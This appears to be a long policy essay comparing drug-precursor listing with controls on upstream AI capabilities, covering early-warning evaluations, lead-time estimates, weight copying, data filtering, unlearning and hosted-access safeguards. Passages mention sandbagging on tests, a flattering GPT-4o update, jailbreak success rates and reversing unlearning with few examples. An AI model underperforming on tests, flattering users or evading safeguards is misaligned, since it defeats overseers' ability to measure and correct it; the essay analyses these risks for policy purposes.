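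Some evidence comes from controls on finished drugs. The United States controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and China did so in 2019. In testimony cited by the European Commission, the US Department of Justice credited the American measure with greatly slowing the appearance of new fentanyl variants. But the department was defending its own policy, and a slowdown in new variants doesn't show that people used fewer opioids.

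A simple model shows why both speed and breadth matter. Suppose traffickers start looking for a substitute only when their current chemical is listed. If listing takes *L* months and finding a substitute takes *R* months, traffickers have no usable chemical for *R*/(*L* + *R*) of the time.

| | Listing takes 12 months | Listing takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement takes 3 months** | 20% | 50% |
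| **Replacement takes 9 months** | 43% | 75% |

Faster decisions reduce *L*. Listing closely related chemicals in advance increases *R*, because traffickers have to find a less similar substitute. But traffickers often prepare the next substitute early, which brings *R* close to zero for easy replacements. Faster decisions then achieve little, so a regulator also has to make the easy replacements unavailable.

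### Objections to listing in advance

The legal objection is that the commission ignored a condition in the treaty. Its 2022 resolution could not remove that condition, since INCB itself describes UN resolutions as recommended and not binding. Defenders can reply that frequent use is one of four factors INCB considers, and that the commission may also consider any other relevant factor. They can add that the tables have long included the salts of listed substances, with no need for evidence that traffickers use each salt. Unanimity made the decision easier to defend politically, but most of the convention's members (191 states plus the EU) have no seat on the commission.

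I think the reply is good enough for chemicals that differ slightly from one in heavy illicit use and have no other purpose. It would be much weaker for a chemical with a large lawful market. If a commission could list such a chemical on suspicion alone, the main limit on its powers would no longer apply.

Listing chemicals in advance can also cover too much. The European Commission estimates that about 1,200 licensed firms each spend an hour and a half checking a new entry, at a total cost of roughly €64,000. At that rate, 400 new entries would cost about €26 million, though firms could probably check a well-defined family faster than 400 separate names. Of the 15 firms that reported side effects from the growth of designer precursors, six said it had limited access to certain substances, making research harder or more expensive. Enforcement is also difficult because a customs laboratory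 cannot easily confirm a chemical's identity without a reference sample.

### The EU proposal

Bąkowski's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) says that changes in drug markets have strained the EU's practice of listing individual substances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in December 2025, would merge the EU's two existing regulations and create a separate category for designer precursors.

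While preparing the list, the Commission compared two sizes. The smaller list would start from certain base molecules, allow a limited number of precise changes to each, and cover 100 to 200 substances. The larger would allow more changes and cover 300 to 400. It would be harder to get around and would probably last longer before needing revision, but it would also affect more research. Other countries have gone further. The United States has listed whole families of derivatives without limits on their size, and Canada has listed derivatives in general.

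The proposal would also relax some controls. Digital procedures and lighter paperwork for ordinary chemicals would save about €25 million a year, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament approved an amended version of the proposed rules in early November 2026, by 85 votes to four with six abstentions. The amended version would keep the ban on designer precursors but allow researchers, universities and businesses to work with some of them after notifying the authorities or obtaining a licence. It would also let a country temporarily restrict a new substance that posed a serious or imminent threat, and the Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU should act. Parliament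 and national governments still have to agree on a final text, so the old regulations remain in force.

### Who could keep a list for AI

A list of AI capabilities would need someone to propose entries, someone to assess them and someone to decide on them. The 1988 convention divides this work among governments, INCB and the commission. AI companies do all of it themselves for their own safety frameworks.

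Companies can update their policies quickly. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and began another rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025.

Some of these revisions added protections. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Others loosened commitments. Besides turning its early trigger for self-replication into a checkpoint, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025 so that the standard no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. About a week later, Anthropic applied that standard to a model for the first time. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It also allows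 OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Loosening a rule can be justified. Chemical regulators need to delete entries too, and a company that could never correct an overcautious threshold would be reluctant to set one early. But the company making the change may benefit from it, sometimes just as a model is about to reach the threshold. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. This lets outsiders criticise a change but not prevent it. A waiting period for looser rules, like the 180 days in the drug convention, would make it harder to change a rule for the sake of one model, and companies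 could still tighten rules immediately.

Standards bodies would be more independent, and Pistillo's proposal for a shared list relies on them, but they usually take years to act. Government AI institutes can test models and have staff who understand the results. This makes them a natural counterpart to INCB, but their role is less secure because it depends on the government of the day, while INCB's is protected by treaty. In June 2025, for example, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mandate to put more emphasis on competitiveness.

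Only governments can bind every company in a country. They could leave the scientific assessment to an institute, as the drug commission leaves it to INCB, and keep the decision about controls. They could also let the institute impose temporary controls that expire unless the government confirms them. This would avoid a delay of a year or more, during which AI models can change a great deal. An expiry date would also prevent entries from staying on a list because nobody can assemble a majority to remove them.

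### Reporting capabilities before they are public

Whoever keeps the list has to find out about new capabilities early. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a reporting system for the United States modeled on how security researchers disclose software flaws. "Finders", such as company staff and outside testers, would report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, so that they had time to prepare before the information became public.

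The proposal put the coordinator in the Commerce Department, with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report, which is little compared with the cost of developing an advanced model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a related paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that developers, government agencies and outside experts agree on common terms for such reports, and that companies set up a way for independent researchers to report what they find.

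Part of the plan depended on an executive order that required AI companies to report safety test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a new administration might overturn it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As fallbacks, they suggested voluntary agreements with companies or an independent coordinator outside government. Either could still work, but companies could decline to take part, and those with the most worrying results might have the most reason to do so.

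Reporting suits upstream capabilities because it can start before anyone has decided that a capability is dangerous enough to restrict. It could also supply evidence for that decision, much as reports of seizures and suspicious orders help the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) choose what to assess.

### Families and catch-all rules for capabilities

The four ways of covering chemicals have rough equivalents in AI. Naming a substance is like setting a threshold score on a specific test. Anyone can check the score, but a model that has the skill may still do badly on the test, for example because the questions have an unfamiliar format. OpenAI's research categories already work much like a watch list.

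A family would be a class of related tasks, such as finding flaws in any kind of software. Chemists can check whether a molecule belongs to a family by looking at its structure, but skills have no comparable structure to check. A list-keeper would have to describe the class in words, illustrate it with varied tests, and keep some of those tests secret so that developers could not train a model to fail them. INCB's phrase "readily applicable means" suggests that a skill could belong to the same family as a listed one if a little extra training or better software tools would turn it into the listed skill.

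Overbreadth would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for the esters in March 2024, because the esters had no known lawful use outside research, while almost any broad class of AI skill has many lawful uses. This is a reason to attach milder controls to a family than to its most dangerous members. A developer might have to test for and report any skill in the family, but restrict access only to the few that give attackers substantial help. The list could also name exceptions, as two EU countries do for new recreational drugs by combining a general chemical formula with a list of exempt substances.

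A purpose-based rule is easy to write for users. AI companies' terms of use already forbid weapons work, whatever skill the user asks the model for. Such a rule is harder to write for a capability, because a capability such as finding software flaws has no single purpose. The developer may intend it to help defenders, while some customers intend to use it for attacks. The "types and quantities" condition partly solves this, because a company can compare what customers do with what they say they are doing. If a customer claims to be checking one firm's website but scans thousands of unrelated systems, the company has a reason to investigate.

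A catch-all rule could require developers to apply safeguards to any capability, listed or not, that they have good reason to believe would substantially increase the risk of severe harm. This would cover dangerous skills that the list's drafters did not foresee. The EU's experience suggests that such a rule needs to be compulsory, and that officials need to know what evidence is enough to act on. Otherwise a developer could claim that it had no good reason to believe a capability was dangerous.

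### Whether to publish the list

A public list of restricted AI capabilities could show people who want to misuse AI which capabilities matter most. Drug control authorities have the same concern about chemicals, so they publish some lists and withhold others. The tables of controlled precursors are public because traders need to know the rules to follow them. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) shares its list of substitutes and close relatives of controlled precursors only with national authorities, and others can get it only through them. EU governments share their voluntary monitoring list only with firms they trust.

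Because the monitoring list is secret, some firms that trade in the chemicals on it have never seen it and may not recognise a suspicious order, according to the European Commission. In 2023, 16 EU countries together received 324 reports of suspicious transactions. Three countries received about two-thirds of the reports, and seven received none. Possible reasons for the low numbers include limited access to information, complicated rules, and firms not knowing how people make drugs.

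Publishing the broad categories of restricted AI capabilities would reveal little, since companies already publish thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. More detailed information could be dangerous, especially about which step in a weapons project people most often fail at, or which available model is best at that step. The agency that keeps the list could publish each capability's name, the general reason for controlling it and the required safeguards, while giving the tests and results only to governments, developers and vetted researchers. Independent critics would then be unable to check whether an entry was justified, so some of the people with full access should have no stake in either the companies or the agency.

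## Whether intermediate AI capabilities give warning

The fifth premise of the case for restricting upstream capabilities is that they appear, and testers can measure them, before the end-to-end harmful capability does. Otherwise an agency can't act early, however quickly it updates its list. Chemical precursors always come before their products, but an upstream AI capability and the harmful capability it contributes to may first appear in the same model.

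### What an early warning depends on

Developers' safety plans often use a forecasting method described in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Analysts work out how a future model could cause harm, identify the precursor capabilities that should appear first, and design safe tasks that test for them. If a model succeeds at those tasks, the developer stops training or holds back release until it has taken precautions.

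Intermediate capabilities give warning only if a dangerous capability has precursors, testers can measure them, and the tests detect them early enough. Sometimes the order is predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers have no good general method for showing that one capability must come before another. A model might also develop a dangerous capability without first acquiring a skill that people would need for it.

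A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes two ways the method can fail. In one, the precursor appears first, but the dangerous capability follows before the next scheduled test. More frequent testing would solve this. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that a later version of the same model could do markedly better than an earlier one, so a developer that tests only when it releases a model under a new name may be testing too rarely.

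In the other case, the dangerous capability arrives without any earlier sign of the precursor, and frequent testing doesn't help. One possible reason is that both have a common cause, such as more computing power, better data or a new training method, which can improve a model at many things at once. Suppose a precursor appears when a model's general ability reaches 50 on some scale, and the dangerous capability appears at 60. If one model scores 45 and its successor 65, the successor has both capabilities, and no model had only the precursor. If each model gains 20 points over the last, a model will land in a ten-point gap like this only about half the time. Testing partly trained versions makes the jumps smaller, but a new way of using existing models can still suddenly raise both capabilities.

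When a common cause improves two skills together, progress in one can be a good indicator of progress in the other, more dangerous one, even if attackers never use the first. Restricting the first skill would then achieve nothing. A restriction is justified only if the precursor contributes to the harm as well as coming before it.

### When tests underestimate a model

Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, can greatly change test results. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working. Barnett and Thiergart report that its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have placed the same model far below it at first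 and far above it later.

Newer models depend less on specially built tools, but testers can still underestimate them by stopping too soon. AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) improved its performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no special skill from the person running the model. An attacker who can afford a longer run may therefore get more out of a model than its testers did.

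To assess misuse, testers need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, but they don't need to find everything. Developers can give testers an advantage by providing a version of the model without safety training, or by letting them train it further on the dangerous task. Testers lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. People can then keep applying better tools to the same model, so a test result that was accurate at release can later become wrong.

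*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. One of its examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. The tests missed a tendency rather than a capability, but an early warning system could also miss capabilities, because testers look only for what they expect.

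These shortfalls were accidental. A model could also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training it on correct answers might restore its performance, but not for a new kind of attack that nobody has thought of, because nobody would know the correct answers. In the scheming example from Pistillo and Stix, the ability to hide skills is one of the later steps towards the red line, so the tests would be least reliable for the models closest to it.

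### Whether component skills predict success on whole tasks

Even accurate tests of single skills may be hard to use to forecast how a model would perform on a whole project. In early 2025, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy described capability tests as "closer to snapshots" than guides to future development. It listed as open questions whether simple measures reliably predict complex abilities and whether dangerous capabilities can be split into parts that testers can track separately. For its own grants, it preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors, and asked that high scores require models to work out the subtasks and link them without supervision.

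Simulated cyberattacks provide some of the best recent evidence, because testers can count completed steps as well as completed attacks. One simulation, a corporate network attack called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. According to AISI, the best model completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. At that rate, the remaining 22 steps would have taken about four more years. But AISI reports that later in 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in six of ten attempts. The successful attempts may have used more tokens, so the comparison is rough, but the straight-line forecast was still wrong by years.

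A simple calculation shows why success can come suddenly. It assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Under these assumptions, a model that averages 9.8 steps succeeds at each step about 91% of the time, and one that completes six attempts in ten succeeds at each step about 98% of the time. That gain of seven percentage points per step made completed attempts common instead of rare. Testers would get a better warning by tracking the failure rate per step, because its fall from about 9% to under 2% is much more obvious.

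The step counts rose before any model finished the attack, which supports the premise, at least for harms that consist of many visible steps. But different skills can improve at different rates. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. On a separate test of arbitrary code execution (making a program run an attacker's instructions), Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 samples, while the leading models succeeded on an average of 20. Someone who saw only the first result would have overestimated how close Kimi K3 was to the leading models at arbitrary code execution.

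Research tasks show a similar split between coding and judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had still reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If weak judgement is holding back automated research, then strong coding skills appeared early and gave plenty of notice. But automated research can arrive as soon as the last missing skill does, so the most useful warning would have to come from early signs of better judgement.

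### Forecasting a capability during training

Testers might get better forecasts by looking inside a model as it learns. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the simple skill of completing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" appears once and "Marie" appears again, a model with this skill can predict "Curie". Researchers already knew that one precursor of this skill is a part of the network that attends to the previous word.

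Howe trained 45 small models on an artificial language. Thirty could learn induction and differed only in their random starting values. The other 15 could not, because their training text contained no repetition or they had too few layers. This second group made it possible to count false alarms, which can't be done if every model eventually acquires the skill.

In all 30 models that could learn induction, the precursor appeared first, by a median of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. It raised no false alarms in the other 15 models. How well a model predicts text, the usual measure of training progress, was just as good at ranking the models by when they would learn induction, but it gave only about 50 steps' notice. Early, partial success at induction did not predict when a model would learn it. This is awkward for developers, because most of their tests measure what models do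 rather than what happens inside them.

Howe used 15 of the 30 models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within that interval for all of the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new models. It was right for all ten wider models trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the precursor and the skill, so the rule would have failed. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which predicts that the skill will appear after about 1.19 times as many steps as the precursor. With an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times, this rule was right for all five models trained at another new learning rate.

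In another experiment, Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful in itself, so it formed even in models that could never learn induction. It raised a false alarm in all ten of these models. When the warning also required a sign of induction in the model's behaviour, the false alarms disappeared and the median notice was still 1,900 steps. A useful general skill has the same weakness when used as a warning, since a model may acquire it without ever acquiring the dangerous ability.

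Howe also examined public models from three families, all with at most about a billion parameters, and in every family the precursor came first. But induction is a single harmless skill whose workings researchers understand, and Howe says the work has not established the result for large, advanced models. Most of the dangerous capabilities have no known internal precursor. A leading developer also trains one very expensive model at a time and has no matching set of models that cannot learn the skill.

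The warning would also be short. If the proportional rule held for a large model that would acquire a capability on day 60 of training, the precursor would appear around day 50. Ten days is enough to pause training and run more tests, but much too short for any government listing procedure.

### How much lead time a gap provides

Lead time is the interval between detecting an upstream capability and the arrival of the end-to-end harmful one. To estimate it roughly, we need to measure how far apart the two capabilities are and how quickly models improve. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly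 software work.

Suppose an upstream capability appears when models can complete eight-hour tasks, and the harmful one when they can complete 64-hour tasks. The gap is eightfold, or three doublings, which gives about 11 months of lead time. In general, the lead time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap.

By the same calculation, the gap must be at least as large as however much models improve during the procedure, so a slower procedure needs a larger gap.

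| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a change to the drug tables takes effect | 180 days | 3-fold |
| Adding a precursor to the EU's list | Up to 12 months | 10-fold |
| First change to the chemical weapons schedules | 20 months | 47-fold |
| Typical international standard | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |

An eightfold gap would therefore give enough warning for the 180-day delay but not for the EU's procedure at its slowest. If a standard took three years, task length would double ten times in the meantime. To give enough warning of a capability that requires 64-hour tasks, an upstream capability would have to appear at tasks of about four minutes, which would make it too basic to restrict.

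The wait between tests takes up part of the lead time. With an eightfold gap and a test every three months, testers could find the upstream capability up to three months late, which leaves at least eight months to act. Testing every six months leaves at least five. With only one test a year, about one gap in ten would contain no test.

The pace of progress can change. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, an eightfold gap would have lasted 21 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to three times.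 The evaluators attribute most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the eightfold gap would last about five months. Outsiders would find METR's estimate hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the estimate may not transfer

An eightfold increase in task length can add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

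The measurements are also least certain for the long tasks that matter most. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about one model is larger than the eightfold gap. At the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Even for "The Last Ones", a well-studied task, AISI estimates the human time at 14 hours and NIST at 20.

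*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the 11-month estimate by about one month. But the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We can therefore be more confident about how fast models are improving than about how far they are from a particular danger.

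Real work may follow a different trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

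Open Philanthropy expected AI to be better at AI research than at other kinds of research because AI research has faster feedback, requires little physical work and has more relevant training data. Laboratory work lacks many of these advantages. A biologist may have to wait days for cells to grow, however capable the model giving advice. An 11-month estimate from software tasks could therefore be much too short for a biological weapons project. It could also be too long if a model supplied the one piece of knowledge a skilled team was missing.

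### Using imperfect warnings

Supporters of early warnings can reply that they don't need an exact forecast if they leave a wide enough margin. Google DeepMind's safety framework already uses this idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its call for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that shows when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

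When progress is rapid, such a margin brings the restriction forward only slightly. Suppose governments need a year to respond, which requires a tenfold gap at the current pace. If analysts might be overestimating the gap by a factor of 2.3, governments could choose a trigger with an estimated 23-fold gap instead. Models take about 16 months to improve that much, so the restriction would begin about four months earlier.

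Testing for an earlier capability is also cheaper. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same exercise with four-hour tasks would take 400 hours.

A wide margin covers more models that are not dangerous and more skills with lawful uses. This is another reason to begin with reporting and to restrict access only when a model gets closer to being able to cause the harm.

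Safety margins don't help if the intermediate and dangerous capabilities arrive together. Developers still have a chance to prevent misuse by testing a finished model before release and withholding it if it is dangerous, but this requires thorough tests and weights that nobody can steal. Pre-release testing offers less protection against a model that acts against its developers' wishes, because it could cause harm during training or internal use.

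Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the size of the gap they expect, and let outside experts review them. Developers who could not justify those assumptions would have to stop development. A milder version would require developers to record their forecasts and compare them with what happened. Few such records exist, and without them neither developers nor governments can tell how wide the margin should be.

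## How AI capabilities differ from chemicals as objects of control

Early detection is useful only if developers can then withhold the capability they have found. The sixth premise of the case for restricting upstream capabilities is that developers can do this without withholding the rest of the model. Chemical regulators have rarely had to ask whether this is possible, because each chemical comes in its own container. An AI skill is stored in the model's weights, a file of numbers that also holds thousands of other skills, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

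### What copying changes

Making a drug or weapon uses up the precursor, so a kilogram yields only a limited amount, but a model's weights are unchanged even after it has produced a million answers.

One copy of an AI model can serve as many people as its owner has chips for, and a second copy costs almost nothing. Controls on models therefore can't rely on quantity limits, or on exemptions for small amounts like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

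Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare what the plant made with what it sold and used, and a shortfall suggests that someone diverted the rest. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking stock and might detect it only from computer security logs.

Customs officers also have little to inspect when a model is exported. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in about four and a half hours. When police seize a drive, they remove one copy of a file that may exist in a hundred places, so they may not reduce the supply as they would by seizing a tonne of acetic anhydride.

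Delay also weakens restrictions on AI more than controls on chemicals, because models can be copied. Listing a precursor is still useful years after traffickers discover it, because they need fresh supplies. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A restriction imposed a month after a model's weights are published can affect later models, but not the one already published.

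Running a model takes chips and electricity, so a company that hosts one can still measure how much each customer uses it, even though nobody can measure how much of the model a person possesses.

### What bundling changes

A government can restrict one solvent without restricting others, but a model's skills overlap, so changing one can affect others in ways that developers don't expect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers further trained models only to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

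Some capabilities overlap because the tasks themselves require the same understanding. Finding flaws in a program and writing a program without flaws both require understanding how the program behaves. A control list can name flaw-finding as a separate skill, but a developer who tried to remove it from a model would probably also damage the model's ability to write programs without flaws.

If developers can't separate a skill from the rest of a model, a government worried about that skill may end up restricting the whole model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government cited national security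 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*) and agreed to lift the controls less than three weeks later (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). In the meantime, customers who used the models for ordinary work also lost access to them.

In one respect, though, AI is easier to control than chemicals. A solvent dissolves paint and drug residues equally well, whoever owns it, but the same hosted model can answer one person's question and refuse another's. Developers may therefore be able to allow some uses of a skill and block others, even when they can't separate the skill from the rest of the model.

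### Where a gate can attach

Developers and governments can place a gate at several points between the text a model learns from and the actions it takes.

| Point of control | How the gate works | What it can separate | What remains after someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out text on a dangerous subject | Subjects with their own literature | Most of the protection, until someone retrains the model or supplies the missing text |
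| Weights, by removal | Extra training suppresses what the model knows | Subjects, less cleanly | Little, because brief retraining can restore the knowledge |
| Weights, by security | The developer keeps the file secret | Nothing, since it protects the whole model | Nothing |
| Hosted access | Only approved customers can use the model | Users | Nothing |
| Individual requests | A filter checks questions and answers | Uses | Nothing |
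| Tools | The service grants or withholds web search, code execution or equipment | Actions | Only checks made by the tool's own supplier |
| Computing power | Governments or suppliers control access to chips | Large projects from small ones | Some protection, because the copy needs chips to run |

Controls on users, requests and actions are the best at distinguishing harmful from lawful uses, but they stop working once somebody has a private copy of the model. Filtering and chip controls can still work after a model is copied, but they separate harmful from lawful uses much less precisely. The sixth premise is therefore fairly safe for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For published or stolen weights, it depends on whether developers can remove knowledge from the model itself.

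### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might help with biological weapons, then a trained classifier to choose which of those to remove.

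The filtered models did much worse on questions chosen as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the knowledge when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. Filtering held up more than ten times as well as existing methods that are applied after training.

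That is a strong result against an amateur but less reassuring against a well-funded group, since 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training. Collecting the right text may be harder than paying for the extra training.

A simpler way around the filter is to include the missing information in the question. When the researchers did this, the filtered model could use the information. A model with a search tool might find it itself. How much this matters depends on what the person finds difficult. If the main difficulty is finding the right documents, someone who can supply them to the model has already overcome it. If the difficulty is understanding the documents, the filtered model may still provide the help they need.

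A less thorough filter can have a much smaller effect. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The filter had no significant effect on the model's general abilities.

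In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This preserved more of the related knowledge they wanted to keep. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

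It isn't clear that this trend continues. The best open-weight models now have more than two trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model can learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful passage from huge training datasets. They also report early evidence that filtering works better against complex behaviour, such as helping with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. Complex behaviour requires many pieces of knowledge, so removing some of them disrupts it more.

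Filtering training data is a good way to restrict upstream capabilities that consist mainly of specialised knowledge. It works poorly for planning, writing code or finding software flaws, because a model learns these from the same ordinary text that makes it useful. Even if a developer removed accounts of attacks from the data, the model could still learn enough about software to devise new attacks.

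Timing is another problem, because developers have to choose what to filter before training starts, whereas the warnings examined under the fifth premise come from models that already exist. A developer that finds a worrying skill in a finished model can filter the data only for the next one. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers whom an access rule would allow to use it.

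### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to avoid the timing problem. The developer trains the model as usual, then trains it a little more to suppress a chosen subject. Other methods change how the model represents a concept internally. Either way, the developer can wait for test results before deciding what to remove.

Unlearning often seems to leave the knowledge it targets in the model's weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent research shows that people can reverse it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Anyone with the skill to do this can, in effect, make an equally good substitute for the original model, so restricting access to the original does not stop them.

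*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between filtering and unlearning. The developer labels some text as dangerous, and training on that text changes only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

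When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering caused. It was also harder to undo. Restoring the model's original ability in biology took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after one common unlearning method.

If the method worked for large models, a developer could get two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. That would be the closest AI has come to separating a capability the way a chemical can be kept in its own drum. But 254 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the method may be harder to apply to a skill such as planning, which has less clear boundaries than a subject such as biology. Someone could also steal the complete model.

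### Controls on a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who gets an account, check what users ask and withdraw access later. These controls depend on keeping the weights secure.

Checks on users and checks on requests work better together. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who write inputs to trick a model succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 6.7% chance. A safeguard that stops about 93% of single attempts can therefore still fail half the time against someone who makes ten.

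If the service suspends an account after three suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to about 19%. This works only if the attacker can't open another account, so the developer needs a way to recognise the same person across accounts. Someone with a private copy of the model can try as often as they like, or remove its training to refuse.

Restrictions on tools apply at an even later stage. A model with the skill to break into computers can't do so through a service that doesn't connect it to other computers, but it can still give people explanations or advice. A general ban on tools would hurt many lawful users, because coding assistants need to run code and research assistants need to search the web. A developer could instead let the model run code only in a sealed environment.

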